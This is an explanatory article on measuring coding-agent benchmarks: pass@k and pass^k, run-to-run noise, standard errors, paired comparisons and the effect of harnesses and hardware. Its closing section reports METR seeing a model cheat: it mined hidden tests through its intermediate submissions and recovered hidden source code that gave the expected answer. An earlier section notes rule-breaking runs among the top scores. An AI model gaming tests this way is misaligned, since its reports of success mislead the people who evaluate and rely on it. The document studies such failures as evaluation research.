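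People sometimes estimate an agent's reliability by raising its pass@1 to the power k. This works for Model B, because all its tasks are equally hard. For Model A it gives 21.6%, when the right answer is 60%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems on which their Codex model's chances of success were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 35.8%. The cube of that average is 4.6%. The true pass^3 is the average of the three cubes, 24.5%, nearly all of it from the easy problem.

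As long as the runs are independent, (pass@1)^k is the lowest possible pass^k for a given pass@1, and 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k is the highest possible pass@k. The actual values can be far from these bounds. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on their retail tasks in 2024, its pass@1 was about 61% and its pass^8 about 25%, while 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

The two names are also easy to mix up, especially as some papers print pass^3 with a raised 3. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) at one point calls GPT-4o's 25% its "pass@8". That can't be right, because 25% is lower than GPT-4o's single-run success rate, and extra runs can't reduce the chance of at least one success.

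### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

The largest study of repeated coding runs is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, Devstral-2, and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding and unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. Each model ran in two harnesses, at two temperatures in each. *Temperature* sets how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at temperature 0 a model should always pick the most likely one. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

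The best and worst of the ten scores for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2, run at temperature 0 in a harness called nano-agent, had the widest spread, from 60.6% to 66.6%, so a developer who ran the benchmark once could have published either score in good faith.

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, because servers process many requests together and may do the arithmetic in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings. DeepSWE-preview also averaged only 20.4% in nano-agent at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at the recommended settings.

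Repeated runs of the same task usually diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs was at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django steps through the pages of a long list. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, and the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, while the second solved the task.

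Such a small difference doesn't usually decide the outcome. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, yet most tasks still come out the same way each time. The table compares what Bjarnason and colleagues measured over five runs with what the same pass@1 would imply if every task were equally hard:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5, measured | pass@5, equal tasks | pass^5, measured | pass^5, equal tasks |
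|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

In five runs, Devstral-2 would on average solve 49% of the tasks every time, solve 27% some of the time and never solve the other 24%. It is much closer to Model A than to Model B. Although results could vary on over a quarter of the tasks, its ten scores in this configuration stayed between 61.8% and 65.0% because successes on some tasks offset failures on others. A steady benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an agent will repeat its result on any particular task.

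All three models are much weaker than today's best. The leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were already above 80% when the study appeared, and a model that solves nearly every task has fewer tasks on which its results can vary. Both harnesses kept the whole conversation in the model's context, whereas many commercial ones summarise older parts. Summarising might increase or reduce the variation.

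### Repeated runs with stronger models

Several 2026 benchmarks, including *SWE Atlas*, ran stronger models three times per task. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces another, CropChat, with 242 self-contained tasks made from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. The last column below is pass^3 divided by pass@1. It estimates how often, after one successful run, the next two would also succeed.

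| Agent | Benchmark | pass@1 | pass^3 | Next two also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | SWE Atlas | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | SWE Atlas | 38.0% | 28.9% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | SWE Atlas | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 in Codex | CropChat | 39.3% | 23.8% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | CropChat | 26.4% | 15.7% | 59% |

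(Codex here is OpenAI's current harness, which shares its name with the 2021 model.)

*SWE Atlas* reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. Its two GPT-5.4 results suggest that a better harness doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to Codex added 5.5 points to pass@1 but only 0.3 to pass^3, so nearly all the extra successes came on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. This evidence is weak because each pass@1 figure has a margin of error of about three points.

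On CropChat, 22.8% of task-agent pairs had mixed results over three runs, 16.2% succeeded every time and 60.9% failed every time. Kimi K3, the best model tested, had a pass@3 of 57.3%, more than twice its pass^3. In the harness OpenCode, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had the same average, a pass@1 of 25.2%, but GPT-5.5 did better on pass@3 (36.0% against 34.3%) and GPT-5.6 Terra did better on pass^3 (16.1% against 14.0%). These differences amount to four or five tasks and could easily be due to chance.

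*SWE-Together* (2026), which ran each model twice on 109 tasks, shows a larger gap. GLM-5.2 led GLM-5.1 by only three points on pass@1 (55% against 52%) but by seven on pass^2 (42% against 35%). After one success, GLM-5.2 would succeed again 76% of the time and GLM-5.1 67% of the time.

In July 2026, Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench went from one run per model to three. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the highest pass@1, at 34.7%, on a measure that requires working code of good quality. Fable 5 led on both pass@3 and pass^3, so it solved more tasks at least once and more tasks in all three runs.

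The three tied models each solved 33 tasks (35%), but only 13 tasks (14%) were solved by all three, and 55 (58%) were solved by at least one. A good part of what looks like specialisation could be ordinary variation between runs, because a single model also solves different tasks from one run to the next. In three runs on CropChat, Kimi K3 solved 39% of tasks per run, 24% in all three runs and 57% in at least one. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

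Some of the inconsistency may also come from the graders. Senior SWE-Bench and SWE Atlas both use language models to judge quality, and a judge that changes its verdict on the same patch makes the agent look less reliable than it is. Ehrenberg's team now averages the scores of two judge models, which made the grades more stable when the models judged the same patch again. *SWE Atlas* tested its judge by having it grade 30 answers five times each, and the verdicts agreed on 99.2% of the items. But if an answer has ten required items and the disagreements fall at random, about one answer in thirteen would have an item on which the judge changes its verdict.

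*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, and that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. This may be partly because the paper treats consistency separately from success. A model that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and it becomes less consistent when it starts to solve some of them. The paper predates the current generation of models.

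*EvoWeb* (2026) reports a newer, more encouraging result. It had agents extend 32 web applications through ten successive requests, and repeated the whole evaluation three times. The standard deviation of its main score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and individual results can change even when the total is stable, as they did for Devstral-2.

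### How reliability changes with task length

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Real agents can catch and correct mistakes, for example by running tests, so this calculation is too pessimistic when the agent checks its work well.

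Khanal and colleagues set out to measure the effect of length. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. They then ran ten open-weight models three times on each task, in two harnesses. These are the averages in the simpler harness, where partial credit runs from 0 to 1:

| Time a person needs | pass@1, all tasks | Partial credit, software engineering | Partial credit, document processing |
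|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

As tasks get longer, agents' success rate falls steeply in software engineering but hardly at all in document processing. This is probably because the number of actions an agent needs doesn't grow in proportion to the time a person needs. Khanal and colleagues estimate that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

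A model's score on short tasks can be a poor guide to its score on longer ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but on the longest, Qwen3 30B scored 34.3% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.5%.

The study gives less direct evidence about repeated success. Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" using pass^k, but for each task length they report only pass@1 and partial credit. They also find that the success rates of their four strongest models vary from task to task about two and a half times as much on long tasks as on short ones. Variation between tasks can't show variation between runs, although they interpret it that way. Model A always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, so its success rate varies between tasks as much as its average allows, even though repeated runs of the same task always give the same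 result.

They also argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. For example, they treat the longer tasks as four times as long, so they expect Qwen3 30B to score 0.758⁴, or 33%, on them, but it scored 22.2%. The same calculation gives 74% for DeepSeek V3, which scored 84.8%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The factor of four is also rough, since the longer tasks take people at least six times as long. The harness also ended any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a small fraction of what Epoch AI allows on SWE-bench Verified. This limit may have cut off some long tasks that the agent could have finished.

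*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which includes proprietary models, examined individual steps. On long tasks, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Early mistakes may have caused later ones, or the later steps may have been harder. The paper concludes that every model will fall below any chosen level of reliability if the task is long enough. That follows if errors are permanent and every step carries some minimum risk of one. But it gives little indication of how long the task must be, and METR's measurements suggest that this length has increased greatly in two years.

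### Retries, one-off jobs and unattended work

The right measure depends on whether someone can tell a good result from a bad one and whether the same job comes up again.

Pass@k is the most useful measure if a trustworthy check exists. For example, a team with thorough tests could run an agent five times and keep a patch that passes. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k answers, and their results depend heavily on the judge. Codex-S, a variant of their model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one try and 77.5% with 100 tries when the real tests were used to choose among the answers. When they instead picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

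An unreliable check can make retries harmful. Suppose a team's tests pass every good patch but also 10% of bad ones, and the team reruns the agent until a patch passes. On a task that the agent can't solve, a single run has a 10% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes. With up to ten runs, that chance rises to 65% if the outcomes are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The team will then probably accept a wrong patch without noticing, whereas a single run would probably have failed the tests and alerted the team. On a task that the agent solves on 20% of its runs, the first patch to pass is correct 71% of the time (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80)), and allowing more retries doesn't improve that share.

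In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested the value of retries on one task. An agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Keeping the best of three attempts that obeyed the task's rules raised the typical score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. This gain is useful because the average scores of the six combinations were only 0.0095 apart.

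Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that kept the highest-scoring program without checking it would sometimes have kept one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that a few runs were enough to get a better program but far too few to rank the agents, because scores typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between combinations.

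When an agent attempts each job on a varied list once, pass@1 is the relevant figure, even if nobody checks the results. Model A and Model B would each complete about 60 of 100 such jobs. A high pass^k is still useful because the user can find out in advance which jobs to hand over.

Pass^k matters most when an agent does the same job repeatedly without supervision, such as updating a project's dependencies every night. A single failure might break the product, and an agent that succeeds on 90% of nights would fail about three times a month. Three runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable enough for such work. An agent with a 90% chance of success passes all three 73% of the time, so a perfect result on a task does little to distinguish it from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. METR's 80% time horizon doesn't establish this reliability either, because it is also an average over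 tasks.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for 100 tries, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who tunes an agent for pass@k might therefore make it less dependable on any one run.

### Consistent failure

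Measures of agreement between runs can give a high score to an agent that is wrong in the same way every time. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which asks agents to improve qualities of code other than its behaviour, includes an extreme case. GPT-4.1 in the mini-SWE harness had an overall improvement score of exactly 0.0 in all five runs, which made it perfectly consistent. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only success, so it would give that agent a score of zero.

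People may wrongly take agreement between runs as a sign of correctness. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it submitted five patches and all five failed. Llama 4 did the same on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four. Gemini often ended a run without submitting anything, so the user could at least see that it had failed. On most tasks, each model succeeded in either none of its runs or all five.

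Because the five failed patches for a task resemble each other, Mehta argues that the models misread these tasks in the same way each time. On one similarity measure, GPT-5's failed patches for the same task scored 0.85, against 0.53 for patches from different tasks. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because any two attempts at the same bug will probably edit the same file and mention the same functions, whether or not they share a mistake. Comparing the failed patches' score with the score for GPT-5's successful patches for a single task would have been more informative.

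Some of the failures could also come from the unfair tests that OpenAI found in its February 2026 audit, since an agent could solve such a task correctly five times and be marked wrong each time. The eight tasks that none of the four models ever solved are the most likely to have such tests, though Mehta attributes those failures to misleading bug reports. GPT-5 therefore probably made consistent mistakes on somewhat fewer than 19 tasks, but faulty tests can hardly explain the gap between its 19 tasks and Claude's seven, since both models faced the same tests.

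Simple instructions did little to help. When Mehta had the models explain the bug before editing any code, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When Mehta had GPT-5 write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, though the number of tasks with five failed patches fell from 19 to 16.

Mehta also gave the models bug reports for bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. The models edited the correct code anyway on 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. Rerunning an agent and checking whether the runs agree wouldn't reveal this tendency. An ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't either, because every task on it has something to fix.

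## Telling a real gain from noise

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 73% on a coding benchmark where the old one scored 70%. The new model may well be better, but other things could produce the same three points:

- The new model had a lucky run, or the old one had an unlucky run.
- The benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit the new model.
- The developer tested the new model in a better harness, or on machines with more memory.
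- The new model used more reasoning effort, and so more computing.
- The developer ran the benchmark several times and published the best result.
- The benchmark's maintainers repaired some tasks between the two tests.

Repairing a benchmark's faulty tasks can raise scores substantially. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their ranking hardly changed. Comparing a new model's score on version 2.1 with an old model's score on 2.0 could therefore show a large gain even if the new model is no better.

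Statistics can estimate how much the gap between two models' scores depends on luck in the runs and on the choice of tasks. To rule out other causes of a false gain, a tester has to keep the conditions the same for both models and report every run.

### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

*Run noise* is the variation in a model's score when it repeats the same tasks. *Task-sampling error* arises because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. Another equally good set of 500 bug reports would give a different score, even for a model whose results never varied between runs.

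Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically falls from the model's true average over that pool. With one run per task, a score of p on n tasks has

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.21/500), or about 2 percentage points, on a benchmark of 500 tasks. On 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, it is 4.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is about ±4 points on the larger benchmark and ±8.4 on the smaller one.

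If a model always gets the same result on the same task, all of this error comes from the choice of tasks. Otherwise, some of it is run noise. With K runs per task, the square of the standard error is

(T + R/K) / n

where T measures how much the model's success rate differs between tasks, and R measures how much its results vary on the same task. Extra runs shrink R/K towards zero but leave T unchanged.

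Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The standard error for a single run is 2.15 points. Removing the run-to-run noise leaves √(2.15² − 1.1²), or about 1.85 points, so even an unlimited number of runs on those 500 tasks would reduce the error by only about a seventh.

Counting every run as separate evidence is a mistake. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, a post on LessWrong, reanalysed 52,104 runs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Treating those runs as independent made the confidence intervals only half as wide as they should be. With the correct intervals, 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. The ranking is still informative, since 77% of all possible pairs differed significantly. The post calls the other 23% "statistically equivalent", which goes too far, because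 89 tasks may be too few to reveal a difference.

Whether task-sampling error matters depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore it. A claim that a new model fixes more bugs in a particular set of 500 therefore only has to allow for run noise. Most readers take a launch announcement to mean that the model is better at fixing bugs in general, which has to allow for both run noise and task-sampling error. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for covering only run noise.

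The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, so it somewhat understates the standard error on coding benchmarks. *SWE-Touch* (2026) randomly sampled 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which three models had produced complete runs, and 101 of the sampled tasks came from Django. A model that knows Django well has an advantage on all 101. Miller's correction for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions share a passage. The effect on SWE-bench is probably smaller, since two Django bugs usually have less in common than two questions about the same passage.

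### Comparing two models task by task

The gap between two independent scores has a larger standard error than either score. For scores of 70% and 73% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points, so the three-point gain is barely one standard error. A gain would have to be about 5.6 points to reach the usual 95% threshold.

That calculation would be right if each model had faced a different set of tasks. When both attempt the same ones, a *paired comparison* is more precise. Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, contribute nothing to the gap. If the new model alone solves b tasks and the old model alone solves c, then

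gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

Suppose an old model solves 70% of 500 tasks and a new one solves 73%, a gain of 15 tasks. If the new model solves 35 tasks that the old one fails, and the old one solves 20 that the new one fails, the three-point gain has a standard error of 1.5 points and just reaches the 95% threshold. If those counts are 70 and 55 instead, the standard error is 2.2 points and the same gain could easily be chance.

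Wang measured paired noise across many model pairs and benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found that with one run per task, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about the same as that of a single score. For models near 70% on 500 tasks, that is roughly 2 points, so a three-point gain is about 1.5 standard errors. On 113 tasks, a gain would have to exceed 8 points to reach two standard errors.

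Extra runs help more in a paired comparison. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out, and most of what remains is run noise, which extra runs reduce. For typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points without pairing or repeated runs. Pairing alone reduces it to 8 points, and adding many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

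Wang also compared two models trained differently from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive saved versions of each model. Models from different companies are less alike, so more of the task-sampling error would probably remain in a comparison between them.

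A developer can easily make a paired comparison between its own models. Outsiders can't make one from a launch table, because the comparison requires each model's result on every task and the table contains only averages.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs each model n times on the same tasks, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of σ from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues derive the n needed to detect a true gain of δ.

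1. The gap between the two average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. To be significant at the 95% level, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors.
3. The measured gap varies around δ. In 80% of experiments, it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below δ.
4. To detect the gain 80% of the time, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

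n ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

The 80% is called the *power* of the test. In the 60,000-run study, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These are the runs needed per model:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. At the median σ, detecting a three-point gain takes four runs per model, and detecting a gain of about six points takes one. If two models were equally good and each was run once, the new one would still score at least three points higher about 8% of the time.

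Selective publication makes this worse. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.7 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If a developer compared its new model's best run with an ordinary run of the old model, more than half of a three-point gain could come from that selection.

Smaller benchmarks have more run noise. If DeepSWE tasks vary as much from run to run as those in SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE's σ would be about 3.2 points, and its four runs per model would be enough to reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. Models that solve nearly every task would have a smaller σ. The formula covers only run noise, so even if 36 runs showed that a new model scores one point higher on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, it might not score higher on a different 500.

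### Fifty-two runs on one task

Teams that test agents on their own work often have only one task and a few runs. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often comparisons that small go wrong, using their 52 runs of each harness and model on the late-flights task.

When they compared two harnesses running the same model by averaging three runs of each, the harness that was worse overall came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest differences between harnesses would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model, by nearly the same formula as above. They picked these differences after seeing the results, so a planned comparison might need more runs.

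They also tested an upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3, which cost about fifteen times as much to run. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of more than seven standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the same combination. With one run of each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time. Detecting the improvement reliably would take about 21 runs of each model.

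The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage shrank from 0.0091 to 0.0027. More runs scored on 2006 flights would have made the 0.0091 estimate more precise, but would not have shown that most of the advantage was specific to that year. The study covers a single task, so its exact numbers may not apply to other tasks, but a team choosing an agent from three trial runs has good reason to distrust the result.

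### Cheaper comparisons

Running a full benchmark repeatedly is expensive. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) reports that the published DeepSWE runs of two models, at four runs per task, cost $3,064. The paper's method, also called DeltaSelect, chooses a few tasks that are informative even when an agent attempts each one only once, and is meant to help developers tell whether a change to their own agent improved it.

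The method starts from DeepSWE's published runs, which cover 18 models at various effort levels. For each task, it picks one run per model and effort level at random and checks how closely the results follow the full benchmark scores. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks tasks higher if their results follow the full scores closely even in unlucky draws, then takes tasks from the top of the list until the budget runs out. Each run is scored by the share of fail-to-pass tests it passed, converted to the scale of the full benchmark, rather than as a pass or fail. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the full score in 95% of the draws.

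Conn calculates that nine tasks, costing $113, could separate Claude Opus 5 at medium effort from Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort. The two are 20 points apart on the full benchmark, which makes the difference easier to detect. Even so, the projected result only just reaches the 95% threshold (p = 0.047), so a real test would reach it only about half the time, well short of 80% power.

In Conn's own use of the method, a coding agent's score on eight tasks rose from 36.5% to 42.4% with revised instructions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The cost fell by 58%, with a drop on every task, which is much stronger evidence of a real change (p = 0.008). DeltaSelect looks useful for finding large changes in quality or cost. A few hand-picked tasks can't replace a broad benchmark for ranking models, and Conn doesn't propose that they should.

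### Harness, machine and effort

Averaging many runs doesn't help if the two models worked under different conditions. Conn reports that changing only the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 2.8. In the LessWrong analysis of version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four harnesses, and Gemini 3 Pro's spanned 4 points.

Conn also ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same eight DeepSWE tasks at three effort levels in OpenAI's Codex harness. The table compares these results with the published runs in mini-SWE-agent:

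| Reasoning effort | mini-SWE-agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5% | 20.4% |
| Medium | 19.4% | 45.5% |
| High | 53.3% | 56.3% |

(The negative score is possible because DeltaSelect estimates the full benchmark score with a straight-line formula.) Effort changed the score by 54 points in one harness and 36 in the other. The harness mattered a lot at low and medium effort but little at high effort, so no fixed number of points converts a score from one harness to the other. These figures are rough because the Codex results come from one run per task, and a repeat at low effort scored 14.8%.

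The machine a benchmark runs on can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of resource limits. With strict limits, the system stopped any task that briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

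Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented most of the crashes but didn't significantly change the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models first install a large set of data science tools. Under tight limits, they run out of memory before writing any code, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

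On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups match. That threshold is too low for claims about general ability based on Terminal-Bench, because its 89 tasks give a standard error of about 5 points at a score of 65%. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new time, processor and memory limits, and report fewer timeouts and errors.

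A tester's own upgrades can also create false gains. Epoch AI's February 2026 overhaul raised SWE-bench Verified scores, though Epoch didn't say by how many points. Anyone comparing an old model tested in January with a new one tested in March would have credited the new model with that rise.

### A common harness or each model's own product?

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use when they compare models. Some run every model in the same simple harness. The SWE-bench team does this with mini-SWE-agent and says it doesn't tune the setup to raise scores. With a shared harness, a model can't beat another just because its developer spent longer improving its harness.

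One reason to test each model in its developer's own product is that people use Claude Code or Codex rather than mini-SWE-agent, and want to know how well those products work. Another is that a common harness may suit some models better than others, because developers train their models to use particular tools. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports results for each combination of model and harness because the harness can affect scores so much.

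The study of late flights supports part of this argument. Upgrading to GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0152 in a harness called pi but by only 0.0055 in OpenCode. If that difference is real, testing models in a common harness shows how much an upgrade helps in that harness, but the gain may be different in others. The evidence is tentative, since the researchers had not planned this comparison and the difference was no longer significant on the 2007 flights.

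Results from a common harness are better evidence that the model itself improved, though someone choosing between products will find the products' own results more useful. The most informative test of a claimed gain would run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. If both models score 70% in the old harness and 73% in the new one, the harness produced the whole gain.

Developers mix the approaches. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE v1.1* page lists Anthropic's published score of 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, averaged over five runs in an unnamed harness. Moonshot tested its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same benchmark in Claude Code, and the public leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent. Small differences between these scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

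### Reading a launch table

A report of a gain should state:

- the gain with its standard error, from a paired comparison if possible;
- the benchmark's version and the number of tasks, including any left out;
- the number of runs per model, and whether the score is their average or the best of them;
- the harness, reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, time and memory for each model;
- whether the developer retested the old model under the same conditions.

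Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 provides a test case. These scores come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' launch documents. The standard errors are calculated here from the scores and the number of tasks, assuming one run per task and no pairing:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Compared with | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
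| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Mythos Preview, 77.8% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | GPT-5.5, 58.6% | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | GPT-5.5, 83.4% | 4.6 | 5.2 |

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic generally ran its models at maximum effort and averaged five runs. It took competitors' scores from their own publications. Averaging makes the true standard errors somewhat smaller than those in the table.

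The gain over Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous model, is about 18 of 731 tasks. The averages alone can't show that the gain is real, though comparing the two models task by task might. R&D World took the older model's score from an earlier document, so the test conditions may have changed. Both scores are also higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI later judged sound, roughly 70%, so some of the 18 tasks may be faulty.

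The lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is more than nine standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. It could still partly reflect different harnesses, or copied solutions of the kind that Scale AI later found. On Terminal-Bench, the lead is smaller than its standard error, and the harnesses differ. R&D World marks GPT-5.5's score as "with Codex CLI", while Agentpedia lists mini-SWE-agent for Anthropic's models. In Conn's comparison, changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points, which is more than the Terminal-Bench lead.

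Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, 3.7 points below Mythos 5. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards rather than to lower ability. In 20.9% of Fable's runs, a safety refusal caused the older Claude Opus 4.8 to take over.

Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1 gave standard errors for at least one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work. Vellum reports that they were 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 29.0% and Fable 5 24.7%. Given those errors, Fable 5.1's lead is far too large to be chance, but the 4.3-point gap between the other two is smaller than one standard error of their difference.

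## Models that cheat on the test

Repeated runs and matched test conditions don't help if a model passes tasks without solving them. METR (2026) defines *cheating* as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR saw both when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it recovered hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

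### What counts as cheating

An agent could pass the Django username task in at least four ways that the grader can't tell apart:

| How the agent passes | What to call it |
|---|---|
| It remembers the fix from its training data | Contamination |
| It makes an honest but faulty fix, and the tests miss the fault | A lucky pass (false positive) |
| It breaks the task's limits to download a later version of Django, and copies the fix | Cheating |
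| It works out the fix from the Python documentation on its machine | Legitimate resourcefulness |

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses the term "solution contamination" when a model looks up an answer during a run. The name makes this easy to confuse with contamination in training, but the two need different remedies because new tasks don't stop an agent from looking up answers online.

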